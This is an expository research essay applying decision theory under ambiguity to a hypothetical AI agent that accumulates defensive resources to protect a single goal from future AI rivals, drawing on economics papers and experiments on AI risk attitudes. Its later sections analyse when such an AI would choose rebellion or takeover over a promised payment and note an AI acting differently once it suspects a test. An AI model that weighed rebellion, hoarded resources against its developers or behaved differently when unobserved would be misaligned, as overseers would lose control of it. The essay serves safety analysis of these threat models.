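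For example, suppose two contestants in an all-pay auction each value the prize at somewhere between 0 and 100. Expected-utility maximisers who think all values equally likely bid v²/200, where v is the bidder's own value. Maxmin contestants who can't rule out a keener opponent, whose value is the higher of two random draws from that range, bid v³/15,000. Someone with a value of 50 cuts their bid from 12.5 to 8.3 because they don't expect to beat a keen opponent. Someone with a value of 100 raises theirs from 50 to 67 because they expect a closer fight against one. If values are in fact spread evenly, the average bid is 16.7 in both cases, but it falls to 15 if the maxmin contestants can't rule out an opponent whose value is the highest of three draws.

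Stong also finds that when contestants are ambiguity-averse, expected total spending is lower in an all-pay auction than in a first-price auction, in which only the winner pays, and lower still in a war of attrition. These rankings compare different kinds of contest, so they don't show whether ambiguity aversion lowers spending within an all-pay auction.

The vase agent is like a high-value bidder, because it wants little except its vase. If the stronger side is sure to win, Stong's result suggests that ambiguity aversion would make the agent arm more and rivals with only a casual interest in its resources arm less. If the contest were a long struggle in which either side could give up, the agent might arm less too.

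Laboratory evidence offers only weak support. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007) found that people bid more than standard theory predicts in all-pay auctions and less in wars of attrition. The low bids in wars of attrition fit Stong's prediction, but other explanations are possible. Kelsey and Melkonyan list several explanations for overbidding in contests, including spite, mistakes and enjoyment of winning. They also cite a two-player experiment in which people spent more when they moved in turn and could see each other's spending than when they moved simultaneously. They think visible moves leave less ambiguity, which should raise spending under their model.

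### Does pessimism increase total arming?

In the security dilemma, mistrust makes both sides arm because they are choosing between peace and conflict, and pessimism about the other side makes peace look dangerous. In a contest, the sides are already fighting over a prize, and ambiguity often makes them spend less because pessimism can make further effort look futile. The same AI agent could therefore start an arms race readily but be reluctant to escalate it.

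The contest models all assume that the contestants exist and know who the others are, and most have everyone choose at once. An agent preparing for future systems moves first and in public view, so the model in which the rival replies fits its position better. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the rival would gain 50 units or 400 from winning. An expected-utility maximiser that thought these equally likely would spend about 23 units on defences, and a maxmin agent about six. If the rival turned out to have 400 to gain, the maxmin agent's smaller defences would roughly halve the two sides' total spending, from about 96 units to 50.

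If the rival's possible gains were 25 and 50, the result would reverse. The expected-utility maximiser would buy 25 units, enough to deter only the less motivated rival, while the maxmin agent would buy 50 and deter both. If the rival had 50 to gain, total spending would be about 35 units with the expected-utility maximiser and 50 with the maxmin agent, whose rival would spend nothing. In these examples, once the two sides are competing, pessimism therefore lowers total arming if the worst rival is too motivated to deter, and raises it if the agent can still deter that rival.

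## How the demand changes as rivals appear and the agent learns

In most of the examples so far, the agent chose its defences once. An agent that had to guard a vase for a thousand years would face the decision again whenever somebody built a stronger AI system. It could save resources for dangers it couldn't yet describe, and what it learned about one rival might change how it prepared for the next. Economists have studied saving and learning under ambiguity mostly for households and investors, so the results below apply to AI agents by analogy.

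### Saving because the model may be wrong

People save partly because their income might fall, and standard theory explains this precautionary saving by the shape of their utility function. Suppose a consumer has the quadratic utility function −(100 − c)², where c is spending, so an extra dollar is worth 2(100 − c). If the consumer will spend 50 next year, an extra dollar will be worth 100. If next year's spending is instead equally likely to be 40 or 60, an extra dollar will be worth either 120 or 80, which still averages 100, so the risk gives the consumer no reason to save more.

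Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (1999) studies such a consumer who also distrusts their model of their income. The consumer follows the entropy-penalised rule and imagines an opponent who can shift the average of each income shock. If the opponent lowers next year's average spending from 50 to 45, an extra dollar that year will be worth 110 on average, so the consumer saves.

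The opponent does the most damage by making losses last. In QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, a permanent one-unit fall in income cuts spending by one unit. A fall that lasts a single period cuts it by only 0.05, because the consumer spreads the loss over the future. Income is therefore more persistent in the feared model than in the best estimate. An AI agent might also fear lasting losses most, since a stronger rival probably wouldn't disappear after a year.

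Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, use numbers based on American data to show that someone who sees only what a consumer earns, spends and saves can't tell distrust of a model from patience. Their consumer has a discount factor of 0.9971, which means that satisfaction a quarter from now counts for 99.71% as much as the same satisfaction today. The interest rate exactly offsets this impatience, so a consumer who trusts the model plans to keep their spending constant. A consumer who distrusts it saves enough that, if the model is right, the gap between their spending and the level that would fully satisfy them shrinks by an average of 0.24% a quarter. A trusting consumer with a discount factor of 0.9995 behaves exactly the same way. Satisfaction a hundred years away counts for 31% as much as satisfaction today with a factor of 0.9971, and 82% with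 a factor of 0.9995.

Descriptions of this result can seem to contradict each other. Hansen and Sargent compare distrust to more patience, while QuantEcon compares it to more impatience. Both agree that distrust makes the consumer save more, but they hold different consumers fixed:

| Consumer held fixed | Consumer who behaves identically |
|---|---|
| Trusts the model, discount factor 0.9971 | Distrusts the model, discount factor 0.9958 |
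| Distrusts the model, discount factor 0.9971 | Trusts the model, discount factor 0.9995 |

In the first row, the distrustful consumer has to be less patient, or they would save more than the trusting one. The 0.9958 comes from applying QuantEcon's formula to Hansen and Sargent's numbers. The formula is

β̂ = β − sβ/(1 − β)

where β is the trusting consumer's discount factor, β̂ is the distrustful one's, and s, about 0.0000038 here, combines the strength of the distrust with the variance of surprises in spending. The lecture on the original paper, QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, describes the distrustful consumer as equivalent to a standard one "with a lower discount factor". That is the wrong way round, because the lower factor belongs to the distrustful consumer.

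A growing reserve is weak evidence that an AI agent fears its rivals, since the agent may just care more about the distant future. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* describes consumers who distrust their models to different degrees but save identically, because differences in their discount factors offset the differences in distrust. But Hansen and Sargent point out that these consumers value risky future payments differently. By analogy, a developer could find out how much an agent would give up for resources it would receive only if a strong rival appeared. Distrust should raise that amount relative to what the agent would give up for an unconditional promise of resources, whereas patience should raise both amounts.

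Quadratic utility also gives the consumer something like a limited goal, because spending beyond 100 would add nothing. The feared shift in income shrinks as the consumer approaches that level, so the consumer has less and less reason to save. The vase agent would behave like this only if its fear weakened as its defences grew.

### What certainty would be worth

Luo, Nie and Young (2015), in *Ambiguity, Low Risk-Free Rates, and Consumption Inequality*, estimate that a typical consumer would give up about 15% of their initial wealth, including the present value of future earnings, to remove uncertainty about their income model. The model economy contains many consumers who can't insure their wages but can hold a safe asset and a risky one. The researchers use an American household survey to estimate how wages vary. They choose how strongly consumers distrust their income model so that the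 model economy reproduces a real interest rate of 1.91% and the observed spread of changes in consumption relative to income. If that distrust is 50% stronger, the share of wealth a typical consumer would give up rises from 15% to 19%.

The estimate depends on attributing low interest rates partly to distrust, although economists also attribute them to ageing populations and money from abroad. When Luo and colleagues fit the model separately to 1980–1995 and 1996–2010, their measure of distrust has to rise from 0.57 to 19, which is hard to believe if distrust is a stable preference. The calculation also compares an economy in which everybody has this distrust with one in which nobody does, and interest rates differ between the two. If only one consumer lost their distrust, they might gain a different amount.

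In that calculation, removing the uncertainty confirms the best estimate, but real information might reveal a higher risk. Suppose the vase agent thinks its chance of loss is 1%, 10% or 50%, survival is worth 1,000 units, and protection follows the slower pattern, in which n units divide the risk by n + 1. An expected-utility maximiser that thinks the three figures equally likely would give up about five units to learn the right one before choosing how much protection to get. A maxmin agent would give up nothing, because in its worst case the answer is 50% and it was already preparing for that. So an agent can save heavily because it fears unknown risks and still not want to investigate them.

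### When evidence widens the range

An agent with several probability models can update each of them separately by Bayes' rule. Suppose it gives a particular AI system a 10% to 60% chance of being hostile, and it has a test that flags 80% of hostile systems and 20% of harmless ones. If the system passes, the range falls to between 3% and 27%. After five independent passes, both ends of the range are below 0.2%, and the agent has almost the same beliefs as one that started with a single probability.

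The range shrinks like this because the agent knows how accurate the test is and keeps testing the same system. If the range started at 0% to 100%, no number of passes would narrow it, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0% or 100%.

Evidence can also make the range wider, which decision theorists call dilation. Suppose the agent knows that the next AI system has a 50% chance of being hostile. An informant will report whether it is, but the chance that the informant tells the truth could be anything from 10% to 90%. If p is that chance, a report of "hostile" changes the probability of hostility to

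0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p

which is anywhere from 10% to 90%. A report of "harmless" changes it to 1 − p, which covers the same range. Whatever the informant reports, an agent that started with an exact probability ends up with a very wide range.

If a hostile system would certainly take an undefended vase, the maxmin agent would choose 21 units of the slower protection before the report and 29 after either report. By its original 50% estimate, the extra eight units are worth about two units less than the agent gives up for them. The agent would therefore give up to about two units to avoid hearing the report. An expected-utility maximiser that thought the informant equally likely to lie or tell the truth would ignore the report and keep 21 units.

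Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, finds similar effects in markets where traders follow Bewley's rule. There, updating every model by Bayes' rule keeps the traders to their plans, while keeping only the models that best predicted the evidence stops the uncertainty from spreading. The second method wouldn't help with this informant, because each report had a 50% chance under every model. A vase agent that followed Knightian inertia and updated every model would still keep its 21 units after hearing the report, since no other amount is better at both 10% and 90%.

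### Plans that the agent won't keep

Before the maxmin agent hears from the informant, its best plan is to hold 21 units whichever report it gets. It abandons that plan after hearing either report, even though it knew both were possible when it made the plan. Such preferences are called dynamically inconsistent.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, show that a maxmin agent avoids this exactly when it updates every model by Bayes' rule and its admitted set is "rectangular". The agent builds a rectangular set by combining every admitted view of what it will learn next with every admitted view of what would follow from each discovery.

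The informant example fails this condition because each model links the two reports. If the chance of hostility in a model is 90% after a report of "hostile", it must be 10% after a report of "harmless". To make the set rectangular, the agent would have to add a model in which the chance is 90% after either report. It would then buy 29 units from the start and never change its mind.

But this consistency requires the agent to give up its well-founded estimate that the overall chance of hostility is 50%, because the enlarged set allows anything from 10% to 90%. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the process as adding experts to a panel until the set is rectangular. Here, the new expert would expect hostility whatever the informant reported, although nobody on the original panel thought so. In this example, the consistent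 agent buys as much protection as the inconsistent agent ends up with, but buys it sooner.

Epstein and Schneider also assume that the agent knows in advance what kinds of evidence it might receive and in what order. A set of priors that is rectangular for one sequence of discoveries may not be rectangular for another. This is a serious limitation for an agent worried about unknown AI systems, because the agent can't list the discoveries it might make about them.

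Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be too restrictive in some cases. But they argue that a theory without it can't predict behaviour unless it also explains how the agent resolves the conflict between its earlier and later preferences. Knowing that the vase agent follows maxmin isn't enough to tell whether it would start with 21 units and add eight later, refuse to listen to the informant, or lock away its spare resources so that it couldn't use them.

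### One generation after another

An agent can learn a lot about one AI system by testing it several times, but a record of several systems may teach it much less about the next one. Epstein and Schneider (2003) illustrate the problem in *IID* with a series of unrelated coins. The agent has the same limited information about every coin, so it has no reason to treat them differently, but also no reason to think they are identical. It might put the chance of heads on each toss between one third and two thirds.

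This agent never learns, because it knows too little about how the coins differ to form a theory about the differences. Even after a million tosses, it would still use the same range for the next coin. It is certain only that the long-run share of heads will lie between one third and two thirds.

The agent's doubt also affects its bets. A bet on heads then tails and a bet on tails then heads each have a worst-case chance of winning of one ninth. But a bet that pays half the prize for either order is worth at least one sixth of the prize, so the agent prefers it to either single bet. An agent that gave every coin the same known chance of heads would see no advantage in combining the bets.

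If the vase agent thinks about successive generations of AI systems in this way, with a chance of hostility between one third and two thirds each time, it keeps 25 units of the slower protection for every generation, however many harmless ones it has seen. An expected-utility maximiser might instead think that all generations share one unknown chance of hostility, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It would start with 21 units, but after eight harmless generations it would put the chance that the ninth is hostile at 10% and need only nine units.

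Neither agent's assumption fits AI systems well. Developers reuse training methods, so one system's behaviour should give some idea of the next's, whereas Epstein and Schneider's coins are unrelated. But later systems are stronger, and harmless behaviour by systems that people could easily switch off may not show what a system would do if nobody could stop it. The agent could therefore learn steadily about familiar kinds of system while its range for the next generation stayed wide. If each generation could do something its predecessors couldn't, the agent's admitted set might never settle.

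### A fixed reserve or a growing one

An agent can reconsider the size of its reserve with each generation of rivals, or choose a size once and keep it. Suppose each generation is twice as strong as the last, and Tullock's formula again gives the vase's chance of survival. The table compares three agents. The first adjusts its reserve to give the vase a 90% chance of survival against each generation. The second also adjusts its reserve each generation, but stops buying when another unit would cost more than it is worth. Each unit costs 1% of the vase's value. The third keeps a fixed reserve of 36 units.

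| Generation | Rival's strength | Units needed for a 90% chance | Units bought when each costs 1% of the vase's value | Vase's chance with a fixed 36 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 97% |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 12 | 95% |
| 3 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 72 | 20 | 82% |
| 5 | 16 | 144 | 24 | 69% |
| 6 | 32 | 288 | 25 | 53% |
| 7 | 64 | 576 | 16 | 36% |
| 8 | 128 | 1,152 | 0 | 22% |

A series of stronger rivals can turn an agent's modest demand into an enormous one, or end it completely. The agent that wants a 90% chance has a satiable demand in every generation, but the amount it needs doubles each time, so it stops gathering only if its rivals stop getting stronger. The agent that weighs up each unit builds its defences until the sixth generation and abandons them by the eighth.

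The fixed reserve protects the vase well at first but poorly later. It gives the vase about a 2% chance of surviving all eight generations, compared with 43% for the agent that insists on a 90% chance of survival in each generation. But developers can know from the start how much the agent with the fixed reserve will take, and they never have to interpret a sudden build-up. They would need some assurance that this agent couldn't break its commitment, because it would have a strong reason to break it by the fifth generation.

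An agent could instead commit to a rule, such as holding nine units for every unit of the strongest rival's measured strength. This would also be predictable, but developers would have to accept that their own progress increased the agent's holdings. An agent following Knightian inertia would keep its reserve nearly fixed without any commitment, but if rivals grew stronger even under its most optimistic model, it would eventually start to add to the reserve.

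### Acting now or waiting to learn

Waiting until a rival appears lets the agent prepare for the rival that exists. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, explain the trade-off with an unemployed worker who can accept a job permanently or wait for another offer. The worker compares the wages from accepting now with this period's unemployment benefit plus the discounted average value of their best choice next period. Waiting is worth more than the average future offer because the worker can turn down a bad one.

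Their worker knows the probability of every wage. To see what ambiguity adds, suppose the vase is worth 1,000 units and a fortress that would certainly save it costs 100. Next year the agent will learn whether a hostile rival is coming, but there is only an 80% chance that it will still be able to build the fortress. If it builds now, it is sure of 900. If it waits and q is the chance that the rival comes, the value is

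1,000(1 − q) + 0.8 × 900q

Building now is better if q is above about 36%. An expected-utility maximiser that put q at 20% would wait, but a maxmin agent that treated any q from 5% to 50% as possible would build, because waiting is worth only 860 in the worst case.

The chance of being able to build later matters as much as the chance of a rival. If the agent were certain that it could still build next year, it would have no reason to build now unless the rival were certain to come. If it knew that this was its last opportunity, it should build if q is above 10%. An AI agent might well think it was losing the opportunity to build, since other systems could take the land and computing power, and developers could get better at stopping it.

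The value of waiting also depends on how reliable the information will be. The example assumes that the agent will learn for certain whether the rival is coming. If it could expect only a report from the unreliable informant, a maxmin agent would gain nothing by waiting and might prefer to act before the report arrived. A maxmin agent would also wait to avoid provoking others if it couldn't rule out a chance above 4% that building the fortress now would lead somebody to destroy the vase.

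The agent may be able to keep its choice open more cheaply. Suppose it could pay 20 units now for a site that guaranteed it could build the fortress later. With q at 50%, its worst case would then be worth 930, more than building now or waiting without the site. The expected-utility maximiser would buy the site too, because doing so would be worth 960, compared with 944 for waiting without it. Like the distrustful consumer's savings, the site prepares the agent for a danger without committing it to a response. But if the maxmin agent couldn't rule out that the rival was certain to come, it would build the fortress straight away, because buying the site first would only add 20 units to the cost.

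## Whether AI systems would reason in these ways

All the results so far assume an agent that follows some rule exactly. Developers could write such a rule into an AI system, but today's most capable systems learn most of how they choose from training, and the way they choose may not match any rule. The evidence about how artificial agents handle missing probabilities comes from small agents that researchers built to study this and from language models answering questions about bets.

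### Agents built to plan for the worst

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they call the first proof of concept of a learning agent that follows infra-Bayesian rules, which combine ordinary probabilities with worst-case reasoning. They tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms, each with its own probability of paying out. They measured regret, how much less an agent can expect to earn than it would with the best policy for the true situation. When they gave the agent ordinary probabilities for everything, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

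In one problem, the first arm pays out with a probability between 30% and 70% and the second with one between 40% and 80%. These probabilities can change every round in ways the agent can't learn. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because its lowest possible probability is higher. At worst, this agent's expected payout is 0.3 per round less than the better arm's, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could fall short by 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of those Bayesian agents choose the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the range would choose the second arm too.

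In another problem, which contains a trap, one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often can also cause a loss of 1,000. The reported losses imply that this happens on about 1% of pulls and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The Bayesian agents start with a probability of being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

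| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does better only when the Bayesian agent is badly wrong about the world. With these payoffs, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm paid more would still avoid it if it assigned a risky world a probability above 4%, so even a vague prior would have protected it. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so its average regret was about 39. An agent that always pulled the better-paying arm would have averaged about 10, even counting the rare risky worlds.

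Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy they tried. This is a simple case of another party responding to what the agent is likely to do, but the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

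None of these experiments tested resource gathering. The agents couldn't save anything, build defences or meet a rival, and nothing carried over between rounds except what they had learned. In the trap problem, caution meant giving up a small gain, so the results don't show whether the same agent would gather more or less to protect a goal.

### Learning to notice missing knowledge

Researchers at DeepMind had earlier tried to train agents to be sensitive to ambiguity. An agent with a memory that trains on many related tasks tends to become Bayes-optimal, treating unknown odds as if they were known. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) gave such an agent the outputs of an ensemble of models, which agree in familiar situations and differ in new ones. The agent learned from its results how to respond to these differences. They report that agents trained this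 way became sensitive to ambiguity.

An agent whose advisers disagree could act on the most pessimistic advice, as a maxmin agent would, or fall back on a default such as stopping. As the advisers see more evidence, their predictions converge and the agent becomes less cautious.

Aryal and colleagues designed their agent to be pessimistic, whereas here an agent's pessimism depends on its history. If unfamiliar opponents were usually weak during training, an agent might learn to prefer ambiguity. Its committee could also fail to flag a new kind of rival, because members trained on similar data might all make the same confident mistake.

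### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human attitudes to ambiguity without any special training. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small language model, a version of Ellsberg's choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown mix of winning and losing outcomes. With its reasoning mode on, the model showed nearly complete ambiguity aversion, although the prompt was meant to be neutral. When the odds were given, it was close to risk-neutral.

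This doesn't show how much the model would give up to avoid ambiguity. An expected-utility maximiser that put the unknown chance at 50% would be indifferent between the two gambles, so it could choose the known one every time without losing expected utility. Lowering the known chance to 45%, then 40%, and so on would show how strong the preference was. The model may also be repeating the familiar human answer from discussions of Ellsberg's urns in its training data.

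The preference also changed with the model's simulated mood. Prompting it to act sad made it somewhat more averse to ambiguity. When Tak and colleagues instead added a signal for sadness to its internal activity, it became less averse, as sad people did in earlier studies. This decrease was largest when the stakes were high.

More evidence exists on bets with known odds. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller sure amount, and looked for the sure amount that each model valued as much as the gamble. For OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, close to the gamble's average of 10. They also rephrased the question in dozens of ways that shouldn't matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers. Claude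 Opus 5's answer shifted by up to about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. Its answers varied the most by the paper's own figures, although the paper at one point calls it the more stable model.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested on an investment task, and the models' preferences changed with the prompt. Their task and method differ from those of Mikaelson and colleagues, so both results can be right. A developer still couldn't safely assume that a risk attitude measured in one task would hold in another. Qwen3-4B's choices also show that a developer can't infer a model's attitude to unknown odds from its attitude to known ones.

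### Paying an AI not to rebel

Developers might also choose an AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would take a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Developers would then pay their AIs and let them spend the money on whatever they liked, within limits, so that an AI whose goals had turned out wrong would have something to lose by rebelling.

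In its main example, Forethought gives an AI with w dollars the utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which can never exceed 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it vast resources, worth almost 1, and failure would leave it with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth

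0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain of being paid. But Forethought's argument works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and an extremely powerful AI might not think so.

Forethought is cautiously optimistic about the training because trainers can check it easily. They can calculate which gamble an AI with this utility should choose, whereas they may struggle to tell whether millions of lines of code follow their instructions. The right choice also doesn't depend on how rich the AI is or what it expects to earn later. Nor do trainers need to produce an exact level of risk aversion, since an AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would still cooperate for about $3.94 million.

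Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried one form of this training on four models with 9 billion to 31 billion parameters. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as it would when shown such a description. They then varied the format of the test questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". Across four of these formats, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on example gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on example gambles worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every gamble designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, and all four models developed a stronger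 preference for immediate rewards.

These experiments used imaginary money, and a model that turns down an imaginary gamble might still attempt a real takeover. Forethought suggests training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes up to $100,000, but accepts that this leaves a huge gap between the tested stakes and those of a takeover. Developers can't safely let an AI practise turning down a real chance to take over the world.

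### Why risk aversion doesn't settle the matter

Forethought's AI maximises expected utility, so it treats an unknown chance that it estimates at 50% exactly like a known 50% chance. It would not avoid Ellsberg's undisclosed urn just because the odds are unknown. The table shows the sure payment that each of four agents would value as much as a chance of winning $100. In the last column, the agents know only that the chance is between 10% and 90%, and the expected-utility maximisers estimate it at 50%.

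| Agent | Known 50% chance | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, expected utility | $50 | $50 |
| Risk-averse, expected utility | $38 | $38 |
| Risk-neutral, maxmin | $50 | $10 |
| Risk-averse, maxmin | $38 | $6.50 |

Forethought's training could therefore succeed completely without determining how an AI responds to unknown odds. That response matters because the odds of payment and of a successful rebellion are both unknown. Suppose an AI with Forethought's utility thinks the chance of payment is between 20% and 90%, and the chance of a successful rebellion is between 30% and 70%. If it uses the midpoints, 55% and 50%, it will cooperate for about $240. If it follows maxmin, it compares the lowest chances, 20% and 30%, and no payment is large enough to make it cooperate.

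Now suppose the chance of payment is between 40% and 70%, and the chance of a successful rebellion is between 5% and 95%. The midpoints haven't changed, so the expected-utility maximiser still wants $240 to cooperate, while the maxmin agent will accept about $13.

Ambiguity aversion helps Forethought's plan if an AI's chance of rebelling successfully is vaguer than its chance of being paid, and hurts the plan if the reverse is true. Forethought recommends paying AIs, building a record of kept promises and setting up legal bodies to honour them, all of which could raise the lowest chance of payment that an AI takes seriously. An AI that suspects an apparent opportunity to escape is a test will also find it hard to rule out that its chance of escaping is very low.

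An AI that fears unknown successors has less reason to trust a promised payment, because a later system could seize the money or push aside the people who promised it. If a maxmin agent can't rule out that this is certain to happen, it gives the payment no value. It might rate rebellion no higher, because the same successor could defeat a rebel.

### What a payment would buy the vase agent

The vase agent would value money only for the protection it buys. If the chance of losing the vase starts at 10% and each unit of money halves it, an agent with n units has a 1 − 0.1/2ⁿ chance of keeping the vase. This curve has the same shape as Forethought's utility function, so even without any training, an agent with this goal and this kind of protection is risk-averse in the way Forethought recommends.

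A stronger rival can change that. Suppose that Tullock's formula gives the vase's chance of survival, that a successful takeover would make the vase completely safe, and that failure or a broken promise would leave it undefended. With the same 50% chance of takeover and 51% chance of payment, the agent cooperates only if the payment is more than 50 times the rival's strength. The payment must exceed 50 units against a rival of strength 1, and 50 million against a rival of strength one million. If only a planet-sized shield would protect the vase, a payment too small to provide one is worth nothing to the agent.

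Forethought expects that training an AI to be risk-averse about resources will also shape its goals to match. But the vase agent's attitude to resources depends on its beliefs about rivals as well as its goal. It could pass every test of risk aversion while it expected weak rivals. If it then learned of a stronger one, it could become willing to gamble for far more resources, even though its goal had not changed.

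Forethought considers whether risk-averse AIs might take over to prevent catastrophes. It replies that these AIs would value making a catastrophe less bad almost as much as preventing it, and that a payment would let them make it less bad. This reply works for an agent that cares about many things, but not for one that cares only about a single vase, because nobody can partly save a vase. Developers might do better to offer this agent protection for the vase instead of money. Forethought suggests asking AIs how they would like to be paid, but an offer of protection would work only if the agent believed that people would protect the vase for a thousand years.

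### An experiment that would separate the rules

No agent in these experiments spends resources on protecting a goal from a future rival. A simulation could test this directly by having an AI guard an object, buy units of defence at 1% of the object's value each, and then face a rival of strength 1 or a stronger one. Tullock's formula would decide who won.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) compares human investors' choices in two versions of the same task. In one version, they know the probability of only one of three outcomes. In the other, they know that all three are equally likely. The AI could likewise play some rounds knowing that the two rivals were equally likely, and others knowing only that either might come. The table shows how many units it should buy under each rule, assuming that it uses maxmin or minimax regret only when it doesn't know the probabilities.

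| Rule | Even odds stated, strong rival 64 | Odds unknown, strong rival 64 | Odds unknown, strong rival 100 | The same, with a free decoy on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, settling on even odds | 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Minimax regret | 10 | 11 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Maxmin | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The decoy, as in the earlier example, fools the strong rival three times in ten. To test for Knightian inertia, the experimenters could start the AI with either 10 or 15 units, let it buy or sell at the same price, and leave the odds unknown with a strong rival of 64. An agent following inertia would keep its starting units, while the other rules would lead it to the same number from either starting point.

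Some decision rules would be hard to tell apart. The entropy-penalised and Hurwicz agents in the earlier comparison bought 14.8 and 13.7 units against possible rivals of 1 and 64, and ordinary variation in a model's answers could hide that difference. An AI might also suspect the experimenters of choosing the strong rival, just as people may suspect whoever filled the urn. An expected-utility maximiser that was at least 98% sure of facing the strong rival would buy about 16 units too. The experimenters would therefore have to ask the AI for its probabilities and check them against its other bets.

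Even a clear result would only describe choices in a short game. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent, and an AI that recognised the game as a test might behave differently when it mattered. The experimenters could add several generations of rivals, hide the choice inside a longer task and vary the wording, but they couldn't reproduce a thousand years of guarding a vase. They might also find that no rule fits the system's choices. It could buy 16 units under one wording of the task and three under another, and its developers would then need to study the effect of wording to predict what it would gather.
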